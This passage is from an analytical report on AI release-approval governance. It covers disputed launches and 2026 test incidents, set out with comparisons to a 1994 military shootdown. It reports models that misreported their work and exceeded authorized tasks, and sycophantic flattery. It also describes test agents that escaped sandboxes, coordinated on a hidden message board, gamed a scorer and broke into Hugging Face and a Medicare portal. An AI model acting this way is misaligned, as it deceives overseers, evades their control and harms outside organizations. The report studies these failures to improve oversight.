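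In that framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any of its models reached that point. It also promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It may have done so in the September post, which has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The April version was still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July.

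### Two models that OpenAI held back

A release approval is worth little if it never stops anything. OpenAI has held back work on two models since August 2026.

On 7 August, after internal tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later, many of the paused projects were still on hold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this type had not started.

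Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that, according to OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese, the pause kept people from proceeding until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. The new monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin.

But this was a pause in work inside the company, shortly after a serious incident, not a refusal to approve a launch. OpenAI released Astra the following month. Press accounts quote several executives but don't name the person who ordered the pause.

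GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, is a better test. OpenAI had intended to release it in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, that it would not do so.

Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized work without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

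Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, telling CNBC that the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. None of these accounts identifies who made the decision. Under the framework, it should have been Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated.

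It is also unclear whether OpenAI used the framework. The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It doesn't track whether a model deceives users about completed work. The framework does let staff argue that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and these test results would weaken that argument. But OpenAI may have applied a separate standard for its products.

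Either way, OpenAI planned a release, tested the model, disliked the results and called the release off, as defenders of release approval would predict. But the problem was in the model itself, and the tests found it. Nobody had to discover that one team had changed something another team relied on. The case shows that OpenAI can act on bad test results, which is easier than noticing that a combination was never tested. OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling than it would have had with the original Astra, because it already had that model on the market and more on the way.

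### High-reliability theory and its critics

High-reliability theory is the study of how some organizations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They found that leaders gave safety a high priority, training was constant, checks overlapped, and staff could report their own mistakes without fear.

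These findings support only part of the case for a single approver. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations at once, without asking a superior, and nobody punishes him for being wrong. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern or request a summary of the test results, but the framework doesn't let an employee stop a launch. A lab could require one person's approval for every release and still let many people stop a release.

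Labs also seem to practice less than carriers do. In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed "deprioritize safety drills" because it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its safeguards. Red-teaming can reveal a weak filter, but it does little to show whether operators who switched the filter off would tell the people who approve releases.

Perrow was less hopeful about management. He argued that people on the spot in a complex system need freedom to deal with surprises, while those in a tightly coupled system have to follow central orders exactly because there is no time to work out a response. A system with both properties therefore needs both kinds of management at once. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers do combine them. Rank matters most in quiet periods, but when the work gets dangerous, people defer to whoever knows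 the job best.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some involving the safeguards themselves. The American record had looked like a success for high-reliability theory because the country had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with a missile-warning radar. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there so the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked the base if it went silent. If the bomber had hit the base, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

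This dispute is hard to settle from history. A long record without an accident could come from good management or good luck, and a near miss can count as evidence of danger or evidence that the last safeguard worked.

Snook agreed in part with both sides. He thought the units over Iraq were skilled and generally reliable but could still have a normal accident when they suddenly became tightly coupled.

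Snook also gave a reason to make one person accountable. Several people aboard the AWACS could have warned the fighters, and he attributed their silence partly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others share a duty. A chief executive who has to sign a release can't easily assume that someone else is responsible for the decision. But the teams below might still check less carefully because they expect the approver to catch their mistakes, and the approver might assume the teams have already checked.

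The approval requirement is also a written rule, so practice can drift from it as from any other. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because staff can reuse those from earlier releases. This is sensible and saves work that would usually be wasted, but the AWACS crews could have defended skipping the helicopter handover on the same grounds. After 30 easy approvals, an executive might read only the first page of the reports and be right to do so nearly every time.

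### What the approver doesn't see

An approver can refuse only what teams submit. Under OpenAI's framework, a small update needs a new review if it makes the model "unexpectedly" and significantly more capable. A new feature needs one if it is significant enough to make the old reports inapplicable. In both cases, someone has to notice the change first. The Safety Advisory Group rules on ambiguous cases, but a team won't ask it about a case they think is clear.

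Google DeepMind has a partial remedy. After a round of training to refine a model, its staff check various saved versions for a material change in capability, whether or not anyone suspects one. But this wouldn't reveal that a product team had switched off a filter, because the check only covers changes in the model.

Suppose teams submit 80% of dangerous changes for approval and the approver stops 90% of those. The remaining 28% get through. Even with a perfect approver, the 20% that nobody submitted would get through. If teams submitted 95% instead, only about 15% would get through with the original approver. In this example, a lab gains more by raising the submission rate to 95% than by making the approver perfect.

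The same applies to the board. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised directors periodic safety briefings, but a board can reverse only the decisions it hears about.

Much of the danger also comes before anyone proposes a launch. OpenAI's employees can connect a model in internal use to the open internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 20 September, a model still in training used a flaw in the company's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Refusing a launch could not have prevented that access.

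The lab frameworks cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against model misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that reaches the High level for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind requires someone to accept the risk of high-risk internal uses if the model might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. It does not require this if the only concern is that people might misuse the model.

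Exposure can also grow after a launch. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it rated Critical. The model first went to select customers in a program for authorized security work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to all the program's approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Under OpenAI's framework, restricting a model to trustworthy customers is a safeguard, so adding customers changes that safeguard. Unless the approver agreed to the whole expansion in advance, someone has to decide each time the list grows whether the original approval still covers it.

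### Approving more than the launch

Defenders of approval can answer much of this by requiring approval earlier and more often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that staff should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, they would write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify it.

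In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further, setting out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each stage. Decisions may also go to the Safety Advisory Group, but again someone below the group has to judge which ones to send.

OpenAI has also built an off switch called the Control Room. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, and it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own switch. But someone still has to give the order, and in August OpenAI said that its monitoring was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If that is still the target, nearly all of the delay could come before anyone gives the order. The officer aboard the AWACS could also have stopped the attack within seconds if he had understood in time what was about to happen.

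The best answer to the problem of unseen changes is a requirement in a less prominent part of OpenAI's 2025 framework. For models at the High level, staff must follow a formal process to authorize, document, test and approve every change to the company's systems before it takes effect. They must also keep full records and be able to undo the change. If this covers the filters on each group of customers, a platform team could not quietly switch one off. But OpenAI lists the requirement among its security controls, so staff may apply it mainly to protecting the company's systems from attackers. Four outside organizations have also been assessing safeguards from inside the company since November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

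These additions make the approval less of a single decision. One person might approve a training run, another the model's internal use, and a third a change to the filter. Every part could then be approved without anyone having approved the whole, unless whoever approves the release also checks that the earlier approvals cover the same version, tools and safeguards.

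## Releases whose approval was disputed

Outsiders rarely learn how a lab approved a release unless somebody complains. Several complaints since 2022 contain enough detail to examine whether a company deployed a model without the approval its own rules required and, if so, why.

A disputed release is a case of drift only if a team had stopped carrying out a written step that others still relied on. Leaders who knew the rule and released the model anyway made a deliberate decision, and an employee who got around a rule that colleagues followed committed a breach. In other cases there was no rule, the rule had more than one reasonable reading, or everyone followed a sound process that gave the wrong answer.

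### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or "downstream deployment."

In 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft reportedly tested it on Bing users in India without telling them. The New Yorker described the test in an April 2026 investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft bypassed the joint board and ran the test without clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it.

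Sworn testimony supports part of the New Yorker's account. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News, she said that test versions of ChatGPT had launched in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval. She took this as a sign that OpenAI didn't uphold its safety processes, but in the New Yorker's account OpenAI objected and Microsoft was at fault. Both could be right if OpenAI's staff objected and then let the matter drop.

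OpenAI's nonprofit board apparently did not know about the India test. Windows Central reports that Sam Altman did not tell the board, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defended OpenAI's turn to profit in his testimony as the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, but that defense does not address whether anyone should have stopped the test.

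Microsoft has also written that the two companies used their review process on GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the testimony, because the joint board could have reviewed the model before its wide release without having seen the earlier test.

The test could have been practical drift, since search companies constantly try changes on small groups of users and the Bing team may have regarded this as another trial rather than a "first release." But if OpenAI advised against the test, someone at Microsoft probably heard the objection and went ahead anyway, which makes a knowing decision more likely.

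By skipping the review, the companies may have missed an early warning. In February 2023, the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version that OpenAI launched in November 2023, is harder to settle. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch and had wrongly cited OpenAI's legal department, according to a press report that SarkariForms reposted. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit boards, who said a board could not accept such conduct. The expert was assuming Molo's facts, according to Piedmont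 Exedra, so his answer isn't evidence that they are true.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony makes McCauley's claim a little more believable, but it describes Altman's general conduct, not this launch.

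If Altman did cite the lawyers to show that the model needed no review, his colleagues would have relied on what they thought another department had decided. That resembles Snook's theory, but the false belief would have come from one executive's statement rather than years of changing habits. One call to the lawyers would also have corrected it. Altman could have made an honest mistake, since people can easily disagree about when an updated version of a model needs a new review.

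### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Its maker, Musk's company xAI, gives it a *system prompt*, standing instructions that apply to every conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. According to Space Daily, one user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name got a short answer followed by a rant that cited the chant "kill the Boer."

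The problem stopped within a few hours. The next evening, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said that someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

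xAI required changes to Grok's prompt to go through code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it takes effect. The company said that this process "was circumvented," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If so, nobody with the authority to approve the change approved it. xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

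xAI attributes the breach to one person. Outsiders can't check this without knowing who made the change. Musk had made similar accusations about South Africa, so the employee may have expected the company to welcome the change.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). Two such changes in three months suggest that the review was easy to skip. A log of every earlier prompt change would help distinguish a breach from drift. If 200 changes had all gone through review except these two, a breach is the better explanation. If 60 harmless ones had skipped it too, then staff had stopped following the rule, and the political change was the one that outsiders happened to notice.

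xAI's promised fix should work in either case, provided that its software refuses any change without a recorded review. The company also began to publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could see changes for themselves.

xAI has openly set aside a safety rule as well. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, Gallagher reports. She replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. Whoever is right about the limit, xAI knew what the model had scored.

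### An "experimental" model without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. It labeled the model "experimental" and published no model card with it. According to Fortune (2025), critics thought this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. At the summit, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

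Google's own rule was to issue technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage (Dataconomy, 2025). It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the release. In the card, Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on tests for dangerous capabilities was "coming soon."

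One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome," according to Fortune. Others complained that it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. That August, in a letter that the activist group PauseAI published, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its summit promise (Fortune, 2025).

The critics complained that the public, including anyone who wanted to check Google's judgment, had to wait three weeks for any safety results. None of this suggests that Google's staff released the model without internal approval. The results were fairly reassuring. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents at MIT, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not crossed the company's thresholds for autonomy.

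Google seems to have applied its publication rule knowingly, but the rule depended on a label that the company chose and could change. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a later edition of the card, states in a footnote that the March version, previously labeled "Preview" in the card, was now "Experimental (03-25)." A promise to outsiders would be easier to check if it took effect when a model reached a certain number of users, regardless of its label.

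### The wording that OpenAI found ambiguous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman wrote that day that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

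At this level, the framework requires safeguards against *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. If so, the release would also have breached California's law SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgment about autonomy.

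The text partly supports both sides. In the framework's table, the column listing required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in a neighboring column, which describes the danger. A critic can reasonably reply that an explanation of why a rule exists doesn't limit when the rule applies.

But a second table in the OpenAI framework covers long-range autonomy separately. It proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for an autonomous model that is also rated High in any of the tracked areas. If the critics are right that every model rated High for cyberattacks already needs those safeguards, this entry would add little for such models, but it would still matter for a model rated High only for biology.

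A complaint made well before the dispute is better evidence that the wording was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review of the 2025 text, lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cyber rating but adds "probably." In a footnote, the reviewer calls the rule confusing to interpret. The reviewer considered OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so a wish to excuse the company can't explain this doubt. Even so, the reviewer's best guess about the rule's meaning matched the Midas Project's reading.

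OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the model inconsistently. It assumed that the model was highly capable at cyberattacks because it couldn't rule this out. But it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyberattacks, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

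For five months, OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of Codex for signs of misbehavior. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the critics read the rule correctly, OpenAI probably broke it.

The people who approved this release seem to have had the information they needed. OpenAI mentioned the ambiguity in the system card it published on release day, so someone had noticed it beforehand. The company could have amended the framework first or met the stricter reading. The Midas Project argued that it should at least have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the rule was clear.

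OpenAI would find it hard to make the same argument again. In July 2026, after OpenAI models spent days breaking into Hugging Face, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI did not answer specific questions about its risk levels and promised a technical report. In February, California's attorney general had declined to confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

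### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

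In this case, OpenAI had followed its process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, safety tests that could block a launch, and hands-on sessions with experts, informally called "vibe checks." OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who still had the old version.

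The automated tests looked good, and users liked the new model. Some experts said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease, and a week later it called this "the wrong call." It has not said who made the decision.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and user tests overrule the experts (Willison (2025)). If, say, one update in 20 has a serious behavior problem, and experts feel something is off in 60% of those updates and 20% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 14%. That would easily justify a few more days of testing aimed at whatever they had noticed, though not cancelling every update that bothers them.

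The users' reactions should have counted for much less. People tend to enjoy flattery, so they would probably have liked a sycophantic model at least as much as a good one. Their approval was therefore no evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The commander over Iraq made a similar mistake when he took routine radio replies as a sign that controllers were tracking the helicopters.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the review did not yet include their work. Leveson would call this missing feedback. The company did have tests for deception and false claims, but it used them mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

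The update also partly resembles the fictional lab's June release. OpenAI made several changes at once, including a new training signal that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Unlike the fictional lab, OpenAI tested the combined changes before launch and approved them as a whole, though it lacked the right test.

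OpenAI took only a few days to withdraw the update. It noticed the problem by Sunday, 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also concluded that no launch is "small", since staff hadn't announced this one because they expected it to be subtle.

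### Classifying the cases

| Release | Classification | How firm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Knowing decision by Microsoft | Fairly firm that approval was missing; moderate on the cause | Evidence that the Bing team never heard OpenAI's objection |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Knowing decision by one executive, if the testimony is right | Weak | Records of the safety review and the lawyers' advice |
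| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Knowing decision about when to publish | Firm on the dates; moderate on the cause | Evidence that staff skipped an internal approval |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sound process that erred, partly for lack of a test | Firm, since OpenAI admitted it in detail | Evidence that staff skipped a required check |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | One person's breach | Moderate, because it depends on xAI's word | A log showing that staff often skipped review |
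| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Unclear rule that OpenAI settled in its own favor | Moderate | Internal messages about what the rule meant |

None of the six releases is a clear case of drift. But even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with drift in up to 39% of all disputed releases. They are not a random sample, because most of them came to light when somebody noticed an odd result or objected to a decision, and people rarely object to drift while it is happening.

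Gallagher describes an episode that may come closer. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance," and the Midas Project asked whether Google had done any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

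A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If she is right, Google pointed outsiders to tests of the older model for seven days. Her inference is plausible, but her group campaigns on the issue, and the jump in the score doesn't prove it, since a company can also improve a model's results by giving it more time to think.

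If she is right, the spokesperson may have made the same mistake as the fictional lab's product team, which found an approval on record and didn't check which version it covered. That would be drift only if the people responsible for the launch made the mistake too. If they had tested the new model and the press office didn't know, Google misinformed outsiders but did not skip its own review. Google's records of which model ran Deep Think that week, and when staff tested it, would show which happened.

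## Test incidents of 2026 in which several teams each assumed safety

Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organizations while labs were testing how well the models could hack. Nobody at the labs intended this, and each time someone was relying on a barrier that failed. These incidents can show whether groups that each consider their own part safe have caused harm together, but not that a lab has deployed a model no one fully authorized, because the tests involved no release to approve.

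### A test with the internet left on

In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic runs some of these tests with Irregular, a security company that supplies the test environments. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during such tests, mostly treating those systems as part of the exercise.

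Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. The company attributes this to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and writes that neither side knew about the open connection until late July. It does not say which side was supposed to check the connection before a test began.

Irregular agrees that the access was a mistake, writing in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available." In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company's website. Irregular normally checks for this, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, and blamed the lapse on "human oversight," meaning that somebody missed the match.

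Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. That is reasonable, but it means a client can't assume a test environment is offline just because the last one was.

Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to notice the break-ins. Anthropic ran the tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public models, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins, and that running without them is safe only if the test is properly contained. It was therefore relying on containment that another company maintained.

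The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next, so at least one had gone unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

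Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. Someone who read the transcripts from 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and someone who read 10,000 about a 36% chance. But anyone who had tried to open a website from one of the affected machines before the test would have found the fault immediately.

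### Three labs with the same contractor

Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In Meta's case, a model exploited a vulnerability in a real outside service. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The AI Incident Database also reports the misconfiguration, which matters more here than the model's identity, but says Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was. It is unclear who was watching the test or how long the fault went unnoticed.

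If three labs rely on the same company to isolate their tests, one mistake can expose all of them, even though a lab might feel reassured that its contractor also works for its competitors. Only Irregular was in a position to notice the same fault in several clients' tests, but it heard about the fault from a client.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and that disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a separate incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI probably learned of this second incident because it had been open about the first.

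Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping tests off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures." He is probably right about the technology, since an open connection is easy to detect. It is harder to make sure that someone at one of the two companies considers it their job to check for one.

### What OpenAI's teams knew before the Hugging Face break-in

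The Hugging Face break-in began with a test that OpenAI ran in its own research environment, without a contractor. The test, ExploitGym, was a set of 898 hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

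Some OpenAI staff had seen the early signs. The company's own account, in its technical report on the incident, gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
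- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The repair accidentally erased the board, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

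Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff linked the attack to OpenAI's own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that they made this link a week after the break-in. It was also 55 days after the first unauthorized internet access.

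At OpenAI, one team had a warning in May and responders had another in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which information gets lost inside an organization, describes this better than Snook's theory, in which nobody has a warning to pass on.

The safeguards do resemble those of 1994 in having exceptions. Over Iraq, each safeguard had acquired one for Army helicopters, and at OpenAI each had one for hacking tests. The company switched off the protections it gives customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Its automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. Each exception had a reasonable explanation,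 but together they left the models most likely to attack something with the least supervision.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so they might do less well against behavior nobody has seen before.

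When OpenAI models exceeded the limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, the Institute had fewer people to go through because it was running the test, monitoring it and able to stop it. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, which doesn't include any time the activity went unnoticed.

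OpenAI is the source of nearly everything known about who at the company knew what. METR's researchers studied the agents' behavior, but the agreed scope of their work excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

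### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

These dates include two delays. OpenAI took more than six weeks to discover the access, and better monitoring might have shortened that delay. It then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, which can't be explained by poor monitoring because somebody at OpenAI already knew about the access.

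The staff may have needed time to establish what the agents had done, leaders may have decided to wait, or the staff may not have known whose job it was to contact the government. Only the last would be a coordination failure between teams. For comparison, Anthropic took three days after identifying all the incidents to contact the organizations its models had broken into.

### A comparison with 1994

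| | Iraq, 1994 | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was supposed to keep the two sides apart? | The AWACS crew, under the task force's orders | Irregular supplied the environment, but Anthropic names no one who had to check it | OpenAI, through its research environment |
| What did others believe? | F-15 pilots thought no friendly aircraft had entered before them | Anthropic thought the tests were offline | Incident leaders thought testing could resume |
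| Who was watching? | Controllers who did not routinely track helicopters | Nobody closely enough, in real time | Security staff, but without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning |
| Who already knew? | The commander who had approved the helicopters' trip | Nobody, though the transcripts recorded it | One team from late May, and responders from 27 June |
| How long did discovery take? | The shootdown revealed the problem at once | At least 12 weeks for the earliest incident | 55 days from the first unauthorized internet access |

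The Anthropic case is closest to the shootdown in how a false assurance led those who relied on it to misread what they encountered. The F-15 pilots took the helicopters for Iraqi ones because their orders implied that no friendly aircraft was ahead of them. Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access, so the models mostly took real companies for simulated ones. In both cases, whoever gave the assurance believed it. A correct description of the test might have prevented the harm even if the models still had internet access, and Anthropic thinks clear limits on the test's targets would probably have been enough.

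The OpenAI case is closer to the failure to tell the fighter pilots that the commander had approved the helicopters' trip. OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders handling a related emergency did not know about it.

In these two cases the labs had weeks to intervene, while anyone who wanted to intervene over Iraq in 1994 had eight minutes. The extra time should have made coordination much easier, but it also meant that no emergency forced the groups to compare what they knew. Even after the July outage, staff could treat the problem as a damaged service that needed rebuilding.

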